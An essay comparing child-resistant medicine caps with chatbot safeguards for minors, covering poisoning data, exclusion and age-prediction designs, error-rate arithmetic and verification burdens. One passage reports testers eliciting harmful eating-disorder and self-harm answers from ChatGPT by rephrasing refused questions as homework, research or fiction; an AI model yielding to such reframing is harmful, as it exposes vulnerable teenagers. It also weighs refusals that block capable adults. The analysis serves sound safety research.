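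It is harder to show that the easier caps saved lives. Packages had to meet the new test from January 1998. According to Bragg's figures, poisoning deaths among children under five averaged 33 a year from 1994 to 1997 and 32 a year from 1998 to 2005. Those totals are small and include every kind of poison, so a modest benefit might not show up in them, though a large one probably would.

### Pills outside the bottle

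Caps that are easy to open do not help if the pills are not in the bottle. For *Circumstances Involved in Unsupervised Solid Dose Medication Exposures Among Young Children* (2020), Agarwal, Lovegrove and colleagues worked with five poison centers that serve more than 40 million people in Arizona, Florida and Georgia. From February to September 2017, when someone called about a child of five or under who had gotten hold of pills, staff asked where the pills had been. Of 7,252 eligible callers, 4,496 took part.

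In 51.5% of cases involving prescription-only medicine, someone had already taken it out of its original packaging before the child got it. The pills were loose in 34% of cases and in another container in 17%. In 42%, the child got the medicine from the original packaging, and in the rest the callers' answers didn't make clear which had happened. For non-prescription products that must have child-resistant packaging, someone had already taken the product out in only 25% of cases.

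The reasons people gave were very different from those in CPSC's older survey. Grandparents who had moved pills to another container most often did so to remember to take them (56%), and parents did so to remember them (37%) or to travel with them (34%). Two thirds of the new containers were pill organizers, with a compartment for each day or dose, and a fifth were sandwich-type plastic bags. Most loose pills had been dropped, left out by accident, or set out for someone about to take them. When the loose pills belonged to a child, the explanation was "getting ready to take it" 65% of the time.

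So many of these adults gave up the child-resistant cap because they needed something a bottle doesn't do, such as showing whether they had taken Tuesday's tablet, and not because the cap was hard to open. People who take several medicines every day need this most. Grandparents' pills were involved in 31% of the prescription cases, and they were in another container 24% of the time, compared with 8.5% for parents' pills. Some of the grandparents' pills are dangerous to a child in small amounts, including certain medicines for diabetes and high blood pressure. In 2023, blood pressure medicines were involved in an estimated 5,800 emergency visits by young children, more than any other product on Bragg's list.

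Poison centers get calls about children who got into medicine, not about those who gave up on a cap, so the 51.5% is not a failure rate for child-resistant packaging. The better the caps work, the larger the share of calls about loose pills, open bottles and pill organizers. If no child could open a closed bottle, those would account for every call. For the same reason, the 42% who got pills from the original packaging do not show that 42% of children can open it, and some of those bottles may have been left open.

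Callers may have underreported how often pills had already been taken out, since admitting to a poison center that you left tablets on the table is embarrassing. The study probably also missed some of the worst cases, because hospitals and other health care settings accounted for 26% of callers who did not take part but only 13% of those who did.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest keeping the barrier around each pill until somebody takes it. A perforated child-resistant blister would let people tear off single doses and put them, still sealed, into a pill organizer. A child-resistant organizer is another possibility, but unless it closed automatically, it would work only if an adult closed it properly after every use, as with caps.

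Some evidence supports single-dose packaging. Calls and emergency visits fell after manufacturers put buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction, in single-dose packs. *Loperamide cases reported to United States poison centers, 2010–2022* notes that iron poisoning also declined among young children after iron supplements came in such packs. In 2018 the Food and Drug Administration required single-dose packs for tablets and capsules of loperamide, a diarrhea medicine, mainly to curb misuse by adults, but the packs may also benefit young children.

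A small plastic valve in the neck of a liquid medicine bottle can slow the flow even when nobody has put the cap back on. Scientific American's *Why a Safety Device That Can Stop Overdoses by Kids Isn't Widely Used* describes how Daniel Budnitz, an epidemiologist who also worked on the poison-center study, persuaded drug makers and regulators in 2008 to begin adding these valves. The valves cost pennies each, and liquid medicines were then sending roughly 10,000 children a year to emergency rooms.

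### Poisons that never had a cap

The rule does not cover some products, including melatonin, a sleep aid, though some companies voluntarily sell it in child-resistant packaging. From 2019 to 2022, melatonin was involved in 7% of emergency visits by young children who had taken medicine unsupervised, according to *Notes from the Field*. When the type of container was recorded, about three quarters of the children had got the melatonin from a bottle. At least half of the melatonin visits involved flavored products such as gummies. About half of the children were between three and five years old, whereas most visits for other medicines involve children aged one or two.

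Poisoning deaths have also risen since their low point of 17 in 2018, reaching 59 in 2021 and 97 in 2022 before dipping to 90 in 2023, the latest year in CPSC's series. Bragg classifies 66 of those 90 deaths under narcotics and hallucinogens, twice as many as in 2021, but does not name a cause for the rise. Feldman (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Peter A. Feldman*, attributed the earlier part of the rise to fentanyl, an extremely strong opioid.

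If Feldman is right and most of that fentanyl was illegal, the increase is weak evidence about whether caps work, because illegal drugs are not sold in child-resistant packaging. The narcotics category also includes prescribed opioids, which come in child-resistant packaging but which adults often leave loose. Without that category, there were 26 deaths in 2021, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023.

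## What carries over from medicine caps to AI systems?

A child-resistant cap works without anyone identifying the person who holds it, because it is much harder for young children to open than for adults. Opening the cap takes skill, while using medicine safely takes judgment, but the two usually go together, since most adults have both and a three-year-old has neither. An adult who is thinking of suicide is an exception, because that person can open the bottle as easily as anyone, and packaging law does not try to protect them.

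A similar barrier for a chatbot would have to stop vulnerable users while letting capable ones through. Spelling may be such a barrier for very young children, since a child who can't spell gets little out of a text-only chatbot, but a voice mode removes it. Teenagers are probably better at getting around barriers than some of the adults who should be let through. A 15-year-old who wants to get past a filter can try a dozen phrasings, ask friends which ones work or install a different app. A 75-year-old who asks about combining two medicines and gets a refusal may give up, so a harder barrier would lock out the older person first.

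Quizzes work no better. A chatbot could ask the supposed nurse how hospitals treat an overdose, but a teenager could get the answer from another chatbot in seconds. Adults have some things teenagers lack, such as a document showing they are over 18, but checking for those means identifying the user.

### What a cap can take for granted

Packaging regulators knew what they were keeping from children and roughly how much of it was dangerous, so they could limit the number of tablets in a blister pack. Some chatbot requests involve similarly definite facts, such as the fatal amount of a painkiller, but nobody knows how much chatbot companionship is harmful. When Character.AI wound down teenagers' chats in autumn 2025, it first limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit over the following weeks, Fortune (2025) reported. No research had established that two hours was safe.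 In a statement quoted by The American Bazaar, the company cited open questions about "how teens do, and should, interact with this new technology" as its reason. Such a limit is a guess, and the company can improve it only by tracking what happens to users.

A cap is also a fixed product, and caps of the same design behave in much the same way. Tech Policy Press' *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025) points out that laws on pornographic websites assume a library of material that somebody can classify. Many American state laws apply once about a third of a site's content is pornographic. A chatbot has no such library because it writes each reply when the user asks. The same question may get a safe answer once and a harmful one the next time. If 2% of replies to a question are harmful, and each reply is independent of the others, a person who asks 50 times has a 64% chance of getting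 at least one harmful reply (1 − 0.98^50). Testers therefore have to ask each question many times, and start again whenever the company changes the model.

A new owner can change the product too. In October 2026, 40 attorneys general warned the court handling Character.AI's bankruptcy that the company's limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026).

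Packaging law only restricts getting into the package, and children still found many pills that adults had already taken out. A teenager refused by one chatbot has far more alternatives. According to an article in Tech Policy Press, after American states began requiring age checks for pornography, some users hid their location and others moved to sites that ignored the law. British users did much the same. The article warns that teenagers could likewise move to chatbots run from abroad, or to models with few safeguards on their own computers.

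Suppose a ban covers 100 teenagers, 70 of whom stop using chatbots while 30 move to a product with three times the risk. Total risk falls by only 10%. If the other product has four times the risk, the total rises by 20%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a company can't tell from its own count of blocked conversations whether a ban made teenagers safer.

A poisoning is a single acute injury, so a delay of a few minutes can be enough to prevent it. A chatbot can also do acute harm, for instance by telling someone in crisis what dose is lethal, but in other alleged cases the harm built up slowly. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* connects Character.ai's 2025 ban with the case of a 14-year-old that developed over months. In a case like that, each reply might pass a filter and a ten-minute test would show very little, so testers would need conversations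 that run for weeks.

Monitoring an account over time can catch slow harm but may react too late to a sudden crisis. Testers at Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute reported that ChatGPT alerted parents only when an account had weeks of sensitive history, and that teenagers on new accounts could discuss suicide for up to an hour without an alert. Brinsa, in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, compares this with a test by a campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Harm, in which two of four parents received an alert within 15 minutes on accounts only days old and the other two received none.

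Finally, teenagers can lie about their age to a chatbot, a problem medicine caps don't face with young children. A guide on Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, warned that users could easily enter a fake age on Character.AI. CPSC's child test accounts for the effort children make to open a package, but a test for chatbots would also have to account for lying and for tricks that spread. A teenager who finds a phrasing that gets past the restrictions can post it publicly, which reaches far more people than a child showing a friend at nursery school how to open a cap.

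Deception also hurts people who tell the truth. If a company ignores the claim "I am a nurse" because anyone can make it, real nurses don't get the answer either.

### Five designs

The bluntest way to protect vulnerable users is to exclude a whole group. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for users under 18 in November 2025. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* quotes a company statement describing the step as "more conservative than our peers." Teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator.

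That restriction was still in place when the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on December 2, names a buyer that will keep the platform running if the court approves the sale at a hearing on December 7 and 8. The buyer will not receive the accounts of users under 18, so existing teenage users will presumably lose the videos and stories too.

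Excluding minors protects only those the company knows about. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that Character.AI has more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. If the company counts a minor's account as an adult's, the buyer will probably receive it and its private chats.

Anthropic excludes minors from its consumer product. People must confirm that they are 18 or over when they sign up, and the company disables accounts that show signs of belonging to a minor (*Age assurance on Claude*, May 2026). *Minimum age requirement access restriction* explains that in some American states the mobile app also uses the age supplied by the phone's app store. Minors can still use the underlying models through other organizations' products, which Anthropic allows if those organizations add safeguards.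 Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since November 12, still has guidelines for such products. A 17-year-old may therefore get help with algebra from a tutoring app that runs on Claude but not from Anthropic's own consumer product.

The main drawback of exclusion is that minors lose useful help. Anthropic's *Updating our usage policy* named tutoring and test preparation as significant benefits for younger users. The value of what Character.AI's teenagers lost is harder to judge. Common Sense Media, which advises against the app for anyone under 18, thought the app might ease loneliness but considered the evidence shaky.

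A company can instead apply one cautious default to everyone. According to Tech Policy Press, OpenAI still barred its chatbots from producing sexual content for any user in September 2025, though the barrier had sometimes failed. This design needs no age check, so no minor is mistaken for an adult. As with a medicine cap, everyone gets the same product, but no one is supposed to get past the restriction, so capable users lose access too.

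Sorting users by inferred age is meant to avoid that burden. OpenAI already gave extra safeguards to teenagers who stated their age at sign-up, and it presented ChatGPT's age prediction partly as a way to "treat adults like adults". But inferring age introduces new mistakes, which depend on how accurate the inference is, and takes some privacy from everyone whose behavior the system examines.

A barrier that takes effort to get past is the closest equivalent to a cap, and chatbots already have one in refusals that users can overcome by persisting. In October 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Harm asked ChatGPT 30 questions about eating disorders, substance abuse, and suicide and self-harm from each of four accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Brinsa reports that the researchers judged 49 of the 120 first answers harmful. They then spent up to 20 more minutes on each of the 71 questions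 that had received safe answers, often saying the question was for homework, research or fiction, and got a harmful answer in another 49 cases. OpenAI objected that the group does not apply its method consistently across AI products. The researchers also picked hard topics, so the results don't show how often ordinary teenagers get harmful answers. They do show that a refusal may fail within 20 minutes if the user persists, and persistence doesn't show that a user is safe, since a person in crisis may persist longer than a curious nurse.

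The delay can still help if somebody acts during it. OpenAI paused the Irish account partway through the second round and warned the parent. Without such a response, an effort barrier mostly stops people who did not want the answer very much. It does nothing when the user can switch it off, as a student can with ChatGPT's study setting.

The fifth design restricts people but lifts the restriction on request. A pharmacist will supply an ordinary cap to any customer who asks, which works because toddlers don't ask. AI companies want proof of age because teenagers do ask for restrictions to be lifted. Anthropic reinstates a disabled account if the user passes a check by Yoti, an outside company, using a selfie, an identity document or Yoti's own app. Anthropic says Yoti deletes the images and reports only whether the user passed.

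Age checks shift work onto capable users, who have to stop what they are doing and trust another company with their face or documents. The check must also be available when they need it. In November 2025, PiunikaWeb reported that Character.AI had warned some adults they would lose access to chat without giving them a way to verify their age. Yoti's age check would also let through an adult in crisis.

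### Weighing the benefit against the cost

In 2003 a group of economists and a law professor proposed a way to judge rules that help some people at the expense of others. Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, called a policy asymmetrically paternalistic if it greatly helps people who make mistakes while doing little or no harm to people who are fully rational. Their test is:

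(p × B) − ((1 − p) × C) − I + ΔΠ > 0

Here p is the share of people who make the mistake, B is the benefit to each of them, C is the cost to each person who doesn't make it, I is the cost of running the policy, and ΔΠ is the change in companies' profits. For an AI safeguard, p can stand for the share of users who need protection. Leaving out I and ΔΠ, a safeguard that applies to everyone is worthwhile if pB exceeds (1 − p)C.

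Suppose one user in ten needs the safeguard and gains 50 units of benefit from it, using an invented unit. The average gain across all users is 0.1 × 50 = 5 units. If every other user loses 2 units, the average loss is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and the safeguard is worthwhile. If they each lose 6 units, the average loss is 5.4 and it is not. The break-even point is a loss of about 5.6 units for each user who doesn't need the safeguard.

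Sorting users changes the sum, because the safeguard then reaches only some of each group. In the earlier example of 1,000 accounts, a high cut-off restricted 80% of minors and 10% of adults, and a low one restricted 95% and 30%. Treating all the minors, and only them, as the users who need protection gives these net benefits per user:

| Who gets the safeguard | C = 2 | C = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 3.2 | −0.4 |
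| Accounts above the high cut-off | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Accounts above the low cut-off | 4.2 | 3.1 |

The company should accept more wrongly flagged adults when the safeguard is a mild nuisance, and fewer when it burdens them heavily. Sorting users by age does better than a universal default in every case here, but at C = 2 the advantage is only about one unit per user. If users value the privacy they give up at more than that, the company should give everyone the mild safeguard and not try to determine their ages. The packaging rules reduce C itself by requiring that caps be tested with a panel of senior adults and by allowing ordinary caps as an option.

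Whoever estimates these numbers has interests that can bias the estimates. A post on the blog Overcoming Bias accepted the argument for a "government run by angels" but found the article weak on how real lawmakers behave. The same doubt applies to companies. Families sue when a teenager dies, while a nurse who gets a useless answer closes the window. A company that fears lawsuits will therefore tend to overestimate B and underestimate C. A company more worried about losing customers may do the reverse.

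A deeper objection is that some harms shouldn't be added together. The formula implies that annoying enough adults would be as bad as the death of one child, which many people would deny. But a society that refused every such tradeoff would have to ban painkillers from homes with children, and packaging law itself allows caps that up to a fifth of the children in the test panel can open. Restricting capable users can also do serious harm. For example, a patient may die if a nurse can't find out how long a hospital has to treat an overdose.

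That reply shows that people do make such trades, but not what rate of exchange is right. CPSC avoids stating a rate by setting a separate minimum for each panel. Choosing the two minimums involves judging how much each group's interests matter, but a good score with one group cannot make up for a bad score with the other.

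## How well can an AI system infer a user's age?

ChatGPT predicts a user's age from the age of the account, its usual hours of activity, patterns of use over time, and the user's stated age, according to OpenAI's January 2026 announcement. *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's current help page, adds the general topics the user talks about. Neither page gives the weight of each signal.

Most of these signals are weak by themselves. Algebra questions at four o'clock on school days suggest a pupil, but a tutor or a parent might ask them too. If its owner respected the minimum age of 13, an account opened when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 belongs to someone who is now at least 17, but a week-old account reveals almost nothing about age. A claim to be a teenager is more credible than a claim to be an adult, because teenagers have more reason than adults to lie about their age. OpenAI accordingly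 accepts a stated age of 13 to 17 but may override a date of birth that makes the user an adult.

OpenAI has not said how confident its system must be to treat someone as an adult, so outsiders can't tell how many adults it treats as minors by default.

Predictions can also change. An adult who has used the unrestricted version for months may learn by email that the account now has teen protections. Adults who prove their age with a selfie or an identity document get full access back, and OpenAI stops running age prediction on their accounts. Everyone else remains subject to new predictions, each of which could be wrong. If each update wrongly flagged 1% of adults, independently of earlier updates, about 11% would be flagged at least once over 12 updates (1 − 0.99^12). The real total would probably grow more slowly, because an account's history changes little from one update to the next.

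Age prediction now affects users more than it did in January, when being flagged as under 18 mainly reduced content such as gore, sexual or violent role play and extreme dieting advice. On August 18, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* announced a separate version for users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom the system estimates to be under 18. According to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*, the chatbot in that version should not call itself a friend or suggest that it has feelings, and users get more frequent reminders to take a break.

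### The 12% figure and "adult mode"

In March 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's system had at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports that about 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week. At that rate, the system would misclassify about 12 million of them. OpenAI replied that its algorithm meets industry standards and that no such system will ever be completely foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

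The 12% figure reflects the system at one point in time, and the system may have improved since. The figure is also an average over all minors. Missing mainly 17-year-olds would be much less worrying than missing 13-year-olds, but the press accounts give no breakdown by age.

The figure drew attention because of "adult mode", OpenAI's planned option for erotic text conversations. When Altman announced the idea in October 2025, critics asked how OpenAI would keep children out, and the company told Fortune (2025) that it was building an age prediction system. In January 2026, its own council of wellbeing experts unanimously opposed the plan, partly because they expected minors to gain access. OpenAI moved the launch from December 2025 to early 2026, then postponed it again in early March. Later that month, the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the mode indefinitely.

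Age errors were only one reason OpenAI shelved ChatGPT's adult mode. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) also describes trouble filtering out illegal sexual scenarios, and investors who saw little profit in the idea. OpenAI said it would first research the long-term effects of sexually explicit chats. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the mode still had no launch date. OpenAI has nevertheless gone ahead with age prediction as the basis for ChatGPT for Teens. Mistaking a minor for an adult does less harm there than in adult mode, because the ordinary adult version still restricts erotic content for everyone.

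OpenAI does not appear to have published how often its system wrongly flags adults. It gave no error rates in its January announcement, and its help page states only that age prediction "is not perfect". TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that adults were getting stuck in the teen version, but complaints can't establish how common the problem is. The Next Web gives an error rate of about 10%, which it describes as one in ten users, without separating minors from adults. This may be the Journal's figure, rounded.

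A 12% miss rate is little evidence of how well the system works unless we also know how often it wrongly flags adults as minors. A system that flagged 88% of all accounts at random would also miss 12% of minors.

### How many flagged accounts belong to adults?

If ChatGPT's 100 million minors were among its 900 million weekly users, about 11% of its users would be minors. At that share, 1,000,000 accounts would include 110,000 minors. A system with a 12% miss rate would treat 13,200 of them as adults and flag the other 96,800. Assuming it also flags 5% of the 890,000 adults, it would flag 44,500 adults, who would own 31% of the 141,300 flagged accounts.

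| Share of adults wrongly flagged (assumed) | Adults flagged | Minors flagged | Adults as a share of flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8,900 | 96,800 | 8% |
| 5% | 44,500 | 96,800 | 31% |
| 10% | 89,000 | 96,800 | 48% |

Adults outnumber minors by about eight to one in this example, so even a low error rate among adults means many adults are wrongly flagged. The effect is stronger where minors are rarer. If only 2% of a product's users were minors, as might be true of workplace software, the same 12% and 5% error rates would flag 17,600 minors and 49,000 adults. Nearly three quarters of the flagged accounts would belong to adults.

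The system is still informative. At the 5% rate, about 1.5% of the accounts it does not flag belong to minors, compared with 11% of all accounts. Whether that is low enough depends on what those accounts can do.

To measure how often it wrongly flags adults as minors, OpenAI would need a sample of adults whose ages it had established independently. Counting the flagged adults who later prove their age would miss some, because some won't bother and others may never notice that the answers they get have changed.

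### Guessing age from what people write

ChatGPT's system can draw on months of account history, but many chatbots have only the current conversation. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, tested how much a conversation reveals about a user's age. They created 8,328 synthetic dialogues in Chinese, some based on anonymous requests for emotional support and others on topics from school textbooks and adult courses. No speaker in the 1,665 test dialogues states an age or school stage, so the system must rely on clues such as homework, parents' rules, rent or shift work. The researchers deliberately chose adults who are hard to distinguish from minors, including university students and people preparing for professional exams.

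A system also has to work out who each clue describes. For example, a mother might mention a school because she is asking about her daughter's exam. The researchers therefore had a small Gemini model quote the words that supported each conclusion and connect them to the person typing. They also gave it similar solved examples. With this method, the model caught 90% of the minors, and 94% of the speakers it flagged were minors. With a plain prompt, it caught 88% of the minors, and 83% of the speakers it flagged were minors.

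These results imply that the full method wrongly flagged about 6% of the adults as minors, and the plain prompt about 18%. Half of the test speakers were minors, so a larger share of the flags were correct than would be in most products. If 11% of users were minors and the error rates stayed the same, adults would make up 36% of the users flagged by the full method and 62% of those flagged by the plain prompt.

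Without the solved examples and other background information, the model caught 92% of the minors but wrongly flagged about 14% of the adults. It caught two more of every hundred minors than it had with that information, but wrongly flagged eight more of every hundred adults.

Real conversations could be harder to judge, because synthetic teenagers may mention school and parents more neatly than real ones do. But ordinary adults may be easier to recognize than the difficult ones in this test. Some conversations lack the information needed to infer age. When 50 adults read 40 of the test dialogues, most of them chosen to be hard, they judged 73% correctly on average. On the borderline dialogues they managed 55%, little better than chance.

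Writing style can make a teenager look like an adult. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, used three handwritten exam answers to the questions "What is happiness? Are you happy?", by students aged 17, 28 and 45. The youngest began, "Happiness is a concept that has numerous interpretations depending on the person", and was unsure whether he was happy. The oldest wrote about wanting season tickets for hockey games. In July 2026 Lee asked six models to match each answer to one of the three writers:

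| Model | Trials that gave the 17-year-old's answer to an adult | Average stated confidence, all three answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 8% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50% | 64% |
| Grok 4.5 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 90% | 88% |

Random guessing would have been wrong 67% of the time, so three of the models did worse than chance on this answer. When Lee asked for an age without offering the three choices, even the best model came close to 17 in only a third of trials.

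The likely reason is that older people tend to write more formally, so a model trained on a lot of text can treat formal, hedged sentences as a sign of age. But people also change their style to suit the reader, and a 17-year-old writing for a teacher may sound like an adult. A teenager who pastes a draft essay into a chatbot could therefore mislead it. To test this explanation, Lee added a sentence asking the models to consider that writers adapt to their audience. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy over all three answers rose from 63% to 84%, while the three weakest models did not improve detectably.

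A design that falls back on a safer version only when the system reports low confidence relies on the system being less confident when it is wrong, but three of Lee's six models were more confident when they were wrong. ChatGPT's age prediction is a different kind of system, and OpenAI may have calibrated it properly. Lee's three short texts show that a model can report high confidence while misjudging the age of a teenager who writes formally, but they can't show how often models misjudge age in general.

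There is less evidence about adults whose writing reads as young. The models Lee tested had to use each label once, so a model that labeled the 17-year-old's answer as an adult's also had to label an adult's answer as the 17-year-old's. That second error is weak evidence because the format forced it. After Lee revealed the true ages, DeepSeek V4 attributed some of its errors to treating enthusiasm for sports and a grammatical slip as adolescent. That is plausible, although a model's explanation of its own mistake may not describe what caused it.

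The best available figures come from the Chinese dialogues, where 6% and 18% of difficult adult cases were wrongly flagged. Neither study tested adults who write simply because of a disability, little schooling or a second language. If models treat short sentences and mistakes as signs of youth, they would wrongly flag these adults more often than others.

### Guessing age from speech

Young children tend to talk to AI systems instead of typing. Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, played recordings of American children to three models that process sound directly: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o Audio Preview and Nemotron 3 Nano Omni. The recordings came from 28 children aged 5 to 10 in one collection and a sample of 250 aged about 8 to 11 from another. The researchers asked each model whether the speaker was over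 13, whether the speaker was over 18, and how old the speaker was, repeating each question three times.

The models judged the children in the recordings to be over 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of the responses that gave an answer, depending on the model and the recordings. GPT-4o had both the lowest rate, with clips of about 30 seconds, and the highest, when the researchers cut the same clips to six seconds. Gemini's age estimates rose with the children's real ages, but on one set of recordings they were off by an average of 1.5 years, compared with 1.1 years for guessing that every child was seven.

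Audio helps models judge a speaker's age. Gemini and GPT-4o each judged the children to be over 13 in 52% of responses when given only transcripts of the 30-second clips, compared with 11.6% and 2.5%, respectively, when given the audio. A product that converts speech to text before passing it to a model loses this benefit. The study did not test software built specifically to judge age from speech, which may do better than these general-purpose models.

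All the speakers were under 13, so the study measured only how often models treated children as adults, not the reverse. A model that answered "no" to every question would have scored perfectly, even though it would have treated every adult as a child.

### Repeated attempts

An age check with a low error rate per response can still let most children through if they can keep trying. Stewart and colleagues tested Gemini on the 28 younger children three times under each of nine conditions, most with added background noise, such as the sound of a classroom or coffee shop. Gemini wrongly said "over 13" in only 6.1% of its responses, but it made that mistake at least once in 27 tries for 19 of the 28 children (67.9%).

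If every response had the same 6.1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 82% of the children would have got through at least once in 27 responses (1 − 0.939^27). The real figure is lower because the errors were concentrated on some of the children. The blog Educated Guesswork distinguishes random errors in age checks from deterministic ones, which tend to recur when the same person tries again. Retrying helps a minor pass a check when its errors are random, but an adult with a young-sounding voice may fail every time if the errors are deterministic.

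A company could ask the model several times and use the majority answer. This would have stopped all 28 children in the noise test, since Gemini did not misjudge any of them in most of its responses. But majority voting can correct random errors, not ones that a model repeats, so it would not have been enough for the six-second classroom clips, where the models misjudged between 12% and 38% of the children in most of their responses.

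### Refusals and silent faults

A model sometimes refuses to guess an age, or the request fails. The reported error rate then depends heavily on whether the product is fail-safe or fail-open. For the six-second clips, GPT-4o gave a usable answer to the over-13 question in only 259 of 750 attempts, and 110 of those answers were wrong. The same results give three error rates:

| How the non-answers count | Calculation | Error rate |
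|---|---|---|
| Left out | 110 of 259 | 42.5% |
| Fail-safe: the product treats the user as a child | 110 of 750 | 14.7% |
| Fail-open: the product treats the user as an adult | 110 + 491 of 750 | 80.1% |

The fail-safe figure looks best because every speaker was a child. If the speakers had been adults, the same rule would have wrongly flagged all 491 non-answers. The 12% reported for ChatGPT is similarly ambiguous. If OpenAI counted minors as caught whenever its system was unsure and fell back on the safer version, part of the success came from that default, which would also wrongly flag adults.

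Software faults can be harder to spot than refusals. In the first round of tests, a software library that sent the recordings to Gemini encoded them twice without producing an error message, so Gemini received unreadable text instead of sound. It still gave ages for 70 of 84 clips and described the children's voices as mature and adult. Its estimates averaged 37, while the children's average age was seven. The researchers spent months looking for other explanations, such as background noise, before they updated the library. After the update, the estimate for one seven-year-old fell from 48 to 7.

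The model itself can also change. In May 2026, while the researchers were collecting data, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o Audio Preview with gpt-audio, which refused the over-13 question in all 924 attempts. Its error rate was either 0% or 100%, depending on the counting method, and neither figure measures how well it can judge age. A company that tested its age check in April would have had a different check in June, and its usual monitoring would not have revealed the change. Stewart and colleagues therefore recommend testing the whole path from microphone to answer, repeating the test on a schedule, and naming the exact model and date in any safety claim.

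### Asking two questions

Some errors show up as contradictions between a model's answers. In 264 of 8,340 pairs of answers (3.2%), a model said that the same speaker was over 18 but not over 13. Nemotron said the speaker was over 13 in 39.5% of one set of clips, but estimated an age above 13 in only 8.9% of them.

Stewart and colleagues used these disagreements to catch errors. Under their rule, a product treats someone as over 13 only if the model answers "yes" to the over-13 question and estimates an age of at least 13. The rule brought the error rate for audio below 3% in ten of twelve combinations of model and recordings. Nemotron's rate on one set of clips fell from 23.8% to zero. In the worst remaining case, the error rate was 13.8%, and 23.6% of the children passed at least once in three tries.

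The rule takes two requests instead of one and may also deny some adults access, which the study could not measure. If each question alone recognized 90% of adults, requiring both would recognize between 80% and 90%. The rule works for children because the two questions tend to produce errors on different recordings. If they also produced errors on different adults, the result would be close to 80%, and the number of wrongly flagged adults would nearly double. The researchers suggest adding recordings of teenagers and adults from a public collection to measure how many adults the rule would wrongly flag, without gathering new data from minors.

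## What happens to adults who are wrongly treated as minors?

An adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a minor keeps their account but gets the teen version. If an updated prediction caused the change, OpenAI emails the user and shows a prompt in ChatGPT inviting them to verify their age. Users can see in their settings whether ChatGPT treats them as an adult, but they can't edit their date of birth there.

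Until an adult wrongly treated as a minor passes an age check, ChatGPT may limit some features and handle sensitive topics more cautiously. It may refuse to act out a violent scene for a novelist, and a 19-year-old university student could run into the protections meant to stop it from doing children's homework. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe* (Fowler, 2026) reports that these homework protections often failed when Common Sense Media's institute tested them. The one clear benefit for wrongly flagged adults is that OpenAI shows no ads in the teen version.

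The way back goes through Persona, an outside company that checks identities. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document, or both. The document must be valid and show the user's full name, date of birth and face, but the user may cover the document number. OpenAI says Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an estimated age. An unsuccessful check may leave the teen protections on, and a user who fails too many times has to contact support, according to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?*

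### Complaints and gaps

When age prediction spread worldwide in January 2026, some of the adults who complained were paying subscribers, and many objected more to the selfie than to the delay. One Reddit user quoted by TechRadar wrote, "If [OpenAI] ask me for a selfie, I'll cancel my subscription." PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that another subscriber had asked during earlier testing why paying by card did not prove adulthood. According to *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026), Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, accepts credit card checks as potentially "highly effective". But some parents pay for their teenagers' accounts, so a card payment does not prove that the person using the account is an adult.

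OpenAI promised in January that adults wrongly placed in the teen version would "always have a fast, simple way" to restore full access. It now warns on its help page that verification is not available for every account, and some users see a "Verify age" option that they can't use because of a fault in the mobile apps. Adults moved to the teen version by an updated age prediction can still verify at any time. The problem therefore seems to affect mainly people who entered the teen version some other way, perhaps by giving a false date of birth when they signed up.

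Some users turn 18 while using the teen version of ChatGPT. OpenAI is still introducing automatic moves to the adult version, and in the meantime new adults have to verify their age themselves, according to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*.

In Italy the age check is compulsory, and OpenAI deactivates accounts whose owners miss the deadline. Owners can recover their accounts by verifying their age through Stripe, a payments company, but OpenAI does not use that check to change an account's age category. An Italian adult in the teen version may have to prove their age twice, once with Stripe to recover the account and once with Persona to remove the restrictions.

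### How well can software judge age from a face?

If the user supplies only a selfie, Persona estimates their age from it. Systems of this kind do this without identifying the person. They first find the face and check that it belongs to a living person rather than a photograph held up to the camera. A neural network trained on faces of known age then estimates the user's age, and the product compares that estimate with the age it requires.

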